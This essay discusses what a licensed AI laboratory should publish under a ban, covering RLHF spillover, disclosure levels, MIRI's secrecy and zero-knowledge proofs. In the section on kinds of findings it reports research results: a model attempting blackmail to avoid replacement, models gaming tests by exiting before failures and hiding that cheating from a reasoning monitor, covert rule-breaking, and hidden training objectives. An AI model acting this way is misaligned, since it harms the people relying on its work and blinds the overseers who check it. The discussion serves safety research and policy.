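A licensed laboratory has to release some of its findings, because other people need them to run AI systems safely or to decide how long the ban should last. These releases can cause capability spillover, which is when a result from safety research also makes AI systems more capable in general. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make models useful.

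### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Programmers normally train an agent by writing a formula that scores its behavior. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, and an agent that pursues a badly chosen score may do things its makers never wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning the score from people. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices with the formula

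chance that the person prefers clip A = e<sup>a</sup> ÷ (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>)

Here a and b are the total rewards the model predicts for the two clips. If a is 3 and b is 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices, while the agent learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it new skills such as a backflip.

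OpenAI then applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests and to rank a model's answers. Training the largest version with this feedback took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, the model it started from. The contractors preferred the answers of a small version, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion.

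The trained models also made up fewer facts. But Ouyang and colleagues warned that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse. When they told their model to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, and by one estimate 100 million people used it in January 2023.

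### Did it speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One critic in the comments argued that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drew roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, mostly because of RLHF. Hardly any other company had implemented RLHF by then. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and apparently did not use RLHF.

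Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training a model to imitate well-written conversations would have worked about as well, and that somebody would have tried human feedback sooner or later. The 2017 paper cites experiments with human feedback dating back to 2009, which supports his claim that others would have tried it. Christiano also thought that researchers had to get a basic method working before they could study how it fails. Many later safety proposals involve training a reward model in the same way.

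Ouyang's team compared feedback with imitation directly. Contractors preferred the model trained with feedback to one trained only on written examples about 73% of the time, when 50% would have meant no difference. So feedback improved the model in the contractors' view, though this doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's popularity depended on it.

The two sides were closer on the size of the effect. Both could accept that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by perhaps 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that without its release, very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought the extra money sped up such AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment does. Multiplying Christiano's whole estimate by that factor gives 3 to 20 weeks. These are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but they suggest a real but fairly small acceleration.

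A licensed laboratory would have a weaker case for releasing a method on the grounds that somebody else would have found it anyway. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the world's effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At that level, a method that would have taken outsiders two years to find could take them 20 or more.

### Measuring capability spillover

Reviewers would need some way to measure spillover before a paper goes out. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether tests of AI safety measure anything other than general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated the one weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This served as each model's capability score. For every safety test they then computed

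capabilities correlation = rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores

Two tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences had correlations of 79% and 62% with model capability. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, and ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. These two supposed safety tests therefore mostly measured how capable a model was.

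*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a research fund that would use this measure and pay only for projects whose correlation with general ability stays under a set limit. A laboratory could use a similar rule to decide what to publish. But a correlation across existing models shows how closely a test tracks general ability, not how a new method affects it. To measure that effect, reviewers would have to train one model with the method and another without it, then compare the two.

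Even this comparison might have missed the spillover from RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that feedback training slightly lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, and they mostly reversed the loss by mixing in some of the training originally used for GPT-3. A reviewer who saw only those scores would have reported no spillover, even though customers found the model far more useful. Reviewers at a laboratory that studies agents would therefore have to include long practical tasks of the kind outsiders want agents to do.

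### Five kinds of findings

| Finding | Who outside needs it | What it gives someone building an agent | What the laboratory can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and warnings | Governments, inspectors, companies running older models | Mostly feasibility knowledge | The model, and any dangerous answers |
| Negative results | Other safety researchers | Little, unless they rule out a way of training | Failed training recipes |
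| Interpretability findings | Evaluators and academics | Occasionally an idea for a better design | Results on the newest models |
| Oversight methods | Companies and agencies that run agents | More reliable agents, and hints for evading oversight | Exact prompts and alarm settings |
| Training methods | Lawful developers of limited systems | A better model | The recipe |

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several companies by putting them in charge of email at an invented firm. In one version, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of trials. Anthropic published the test code, which anyone can run on a model they have access to. Sharing this warning carried little risk because the code doesn't help anyone train a model. A licensed laboratory could release a similar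 test and let inspectors confirm the figures for its own secret models. Warnings about what models are able to do are riskier because they show others what is feasible. If an agent found a way to cut training compute tenfold, for example, the laboratory should probably tell only governments.

A negative result is most useful to outsiders who would otherwise have run the same experiments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can name. Across 113 datasets, detectors built with the tool did not consistently beat simpler ones. This result helps safety teams avoid relying on a weak tool, but it doesn't help anyone build an agent. DeepSeek's list of approaches that failed during R1's development, by contrast, helped all of its competitors.

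Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the steps a Claude model takes to produce its answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often chose the rhyming word before starting the second line, and the researchers could change the line by suppressing that word. Evaluators could use such methods to check whether a model is pursuing an aim it doesn't mention. Knowing that a model plans ahead does not tell a developer how to make it plan better.

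Other findings have helped developers. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Later that year Stanford researchers used tests based on this behavior to find what alternatives to the transformer lacked, and built one, H3, that passed them. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, argues that publishing attracts researchers and criticism to a small field, but that understanding models better also suggests ways to improve them. It recommends publishing most work widely and first showing anything with high capability potential to a few trusted people. A laboratory could also repeat a finding on an old public model and publish only that version, which anyone could check.

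Oversight methods help both the people who run agents and the developers who build them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to monitor the written reasoning of a stronger one during programming tasks. The stronger model sometimes cheated, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail, and its reasoning often revealed this. When the researchers penalized it for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing them down. All developers needed that warning, but a monitor that catches cheating also lets a developer train agents that actually finish their work. A laboratory could publish the principle and the error rates but show the monitor's exact instructions only to approved users, since a future agent might otherwise learn them from its training text.

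Training methods have the most spillover because they change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The model went from secretly breaking rules in 13% of tests to 0.4%, though partly because it more often noticed it was being tested. An outsider could use similar training to make an agent reliably follow other rules, including rules set by a criminal.

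Some training methods only remove abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The resulting model lacked that knowledge, kept its other abilities, and was hard to retrain on the missing subject. The laboratory could publish these methods in full. It could keep other methods secret and let inspectors test the trained models.

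### Arguments for and against openness

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished several kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety measures and about a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. He thought openness about source code and scientific ideas would also spread benefits at first, but near the arrival of very advanced AI it could leave several developers so close together that none could adopt a slower or less capable but safer method without falling behind. A licensed laboratory faces a similar problem, because it can take its time studying a dangerous system only while covert projects are far behind. RLHF is hard to classify in Bostrom's scheme because it is intended as a safety measure but also helps competitors catch up.

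Openness could also weaken a race between laboratories. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories in one country share every finding at once. No laboratory can then gain a lead by doing more research, and each has to take into account all the danger its research creates. With three laboratories, the share of effort going into research falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if they only stop competing for a prize. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same findings. It also assumes several competing laboratories, so its results are not a reason for a single licensed laboratory to publish.

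Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders can respond. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a programmer can fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone automatically. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Publishing centrifuge designs in the 1960s would have been worse still, because the designs help a country build nuclear bombs but not shelters to protect people from them.

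Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the locks. Criminals have used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to get money over the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused would often harm security more than help it. The readers who gain most can apply a finding but couldn't make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The size of that zone depends on what the researchers release. A paper helps strong teams, code helps weaker ones, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Withholding code from a paper would therefore slow a small group much more than a government.

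They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, because every team could make that excuse. They suggest that researchers ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

An appendix to their paper supports the case for sharing safety methods. When the harm is an accident, the remedy is often built into the technology, and careless users are the ones who need it. Someone running a covert agent presumably wants to keep control of it, so withholding a control method would leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. However, fear of losing control may deter some people from running such an agent, and publishing a method would remove that fear.

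A well-controlled AI system can also do more harm when misused. Alignment work aims to make AI do what people intend, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls how often it increases the potential harm from misuse an open empirical question. The paper asks researchers to include a short assessment of misuse in every alignment paper and recommends looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving the owner fine control over the system's behavior. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but opposes halting alignment research because badly aligned models already hurt people.

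Under a ban, the case for sharing is strongest for methods that work on today's public models. Millions of people would presumably keep running these models and could use a better monitor or filter at once. The public would lose much less if the laboratory withheld a method for controlling agents far more capable than these models, because no one outside the laboratory could lawfully use it.

### MIRI's closed research

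In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares, executive director of the safety organization MIRI, announced that the institute would keep most results private unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to fears about the misuse of AI research.

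Soares explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for each result, which show how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and a safety insight like that could be shared with everyone. Probability theory guided the researchers who developed programs that recognize cats in photographs, though the theory can't do this by itself. Soares thought MIRI might not know for five or ten years which kind of insight it had found.

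He also said secrecy helped the researchers think. Some had been holding back from ideas that might speed up AI, and they reported freer and wider discussions in closed meetings. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues before judging its dangers. The policy had exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a new researcher says he and the institute agreed that his own work could be public. A commenter on the post says that a program should be public, without any bureaucracy, if everyone in it thinks it should be.

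Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main secret project had "largely failed". The project's aim was to find a way to build controllable AI without today's training methods. Soares was unsure whether to blame the team, the theory or the difficulty of the subject, and did not list secrecy as a possible cause. Outsiders can't judge the cause, because MIRI published too little of the project for them to find a mistake in it. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work but kept most of the rest private. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

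The policy probably prevented spillover, if there was any to prevent. It is harder to estimate how much it harmed the research. Outside critics might have persuaded the researchers to end a hopeless project sooner, or they might not have understood it, as Soares expected. A licensed laboratory would have more staff to criticize one another's work, as long as compartmentalization didn't keep them from seeing it.

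### Releasing part of a result

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. The aim is to separate the evidence for a claim from the ability it describes. A committee that includes an independent reviewer and an outside expert would record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, and when to reconsider the decision. If the committee withheld anything, it would publish a short notice of this, signed by its members. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members would be new.

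AI developers have given vetted outsiders access to unreleased models since at least 2019. That year, researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to help people detect such text. Other researchers could request the larger versions by email, and these became public some months later. Such access lets outsiders test a developer's claims, but only if they can examine enough of the system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to pursue an odd goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. If a licensed laboratory gave evaluators only a chat window, they might therefore accept a false claim.

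Few alignment papers get even this much checking. Navaie found no independent verification for any of the ten papers in a pilot sample. The sample is tiny, but the upper limit of its margin of error for the share of papers independently verified is still below 28%.

Drug companies have long published their trial plans and their drugs' side effects, but they disclose the details of how they make the drugs only to regulators, in confidence. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends similarly limited disclosure for anyone who builds a system they believe is conscious, because others might copy the system and mistreat it. AI companies' safety reports also present evidence while withholding methods, but without a regulator who has seen what was withheld, the public has to trust the company's choice of evidence.

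Delay works best when people can use the time to prepare. Security researchers often wait about a month before publishing a software flaw, which gives users time to install a fix. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 also gave people time to prepare. But no such fix exists for a better training method, and under a ban the method might still be valuable ten years later. The laboratory could instead tie release to an event, such as outsiders discovering the same method or governments finding a reliable way to detect hidden chips.

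A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one for nuclear disarmament in 2014. An inspector wants to know that a warhead is real, and its owner wants to hide the design. The owner secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with counts chosen so that, for a genuine warhead,

hidden starting count + neutrons that pass through the warhead = the same total in every detector

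A real warhead produces identical totals across the detectors, apart from random noise, so the totals don't show what is inside it. A fake makes some detectors read too high or too low. To prevent cheating, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use with each warhead, including a warhead already known to be genuine. A team from Princeton tested the idea in 2016 with metal cubes in place of warheads.

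Google researchers have already used the digital version to protect a sensitive result. In March 2026 they announced that a quantum computer could break the encryption behind Bitcoin with far fewer resources than earlier estimates suggested. They kept the quantum circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had circuits of the stated size.

Such proofs are harder for AI. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) can prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion weights gave a particular answer, while hiding the weights. Proving how a developer trained a model takes much longer. A system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with only 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. A laboratory could soon prove a hidden model's score on a test, but not that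 its training followed the rules. Proving the score would not show that the test measures safety, and it would confirm to everyone that such a model is possible.

### One laboratory for the world

Some proposals would put all advanced research into one institution. MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, would vet its findings before sharing them, but it would distribute the benefits of its systems fairly among its member countries. Everyone else could still build AI for narrow tasks. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) calls for a 20-year ban on superintelligence and an international laboratory called GUARD, where countries would pool resources and expertise to develop safe, transformative AI.

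A laboratory could share the benefits of its AI without sharing its methods. If it let member countries use a model over the internet, they could distill it by training their own models on its outputs. The laboratory would reveal less if it ran the model itself and released only finished products. Members could learn almost nothing about how the model was trained from a vaccine design or a stronger alloy. But they would have to let the laboratory decide which problems to work on, and a government that wanted help with weapons or codebreaking might prefer a laboratory of its own.

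Secrecy is harder to maintain when a laboratory pools expertise from its member countries. Each member would want its own scientists inside, partly to check that no other member was gaining an advantage, and those scientists would eventually go home knowing the laboratory's methods. Excluding them would protect the methods, but their governments would then have only the laboratory's word that it was following the rules.

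A single institution would also have no peer that could repeat its experiments. Its members could split it between two sites and have each reproduce the other's most important safety results before release. This would require more chips and reveal each method to more people, but it would give outsiders a reason to believe results they are not allowed to reproduce.
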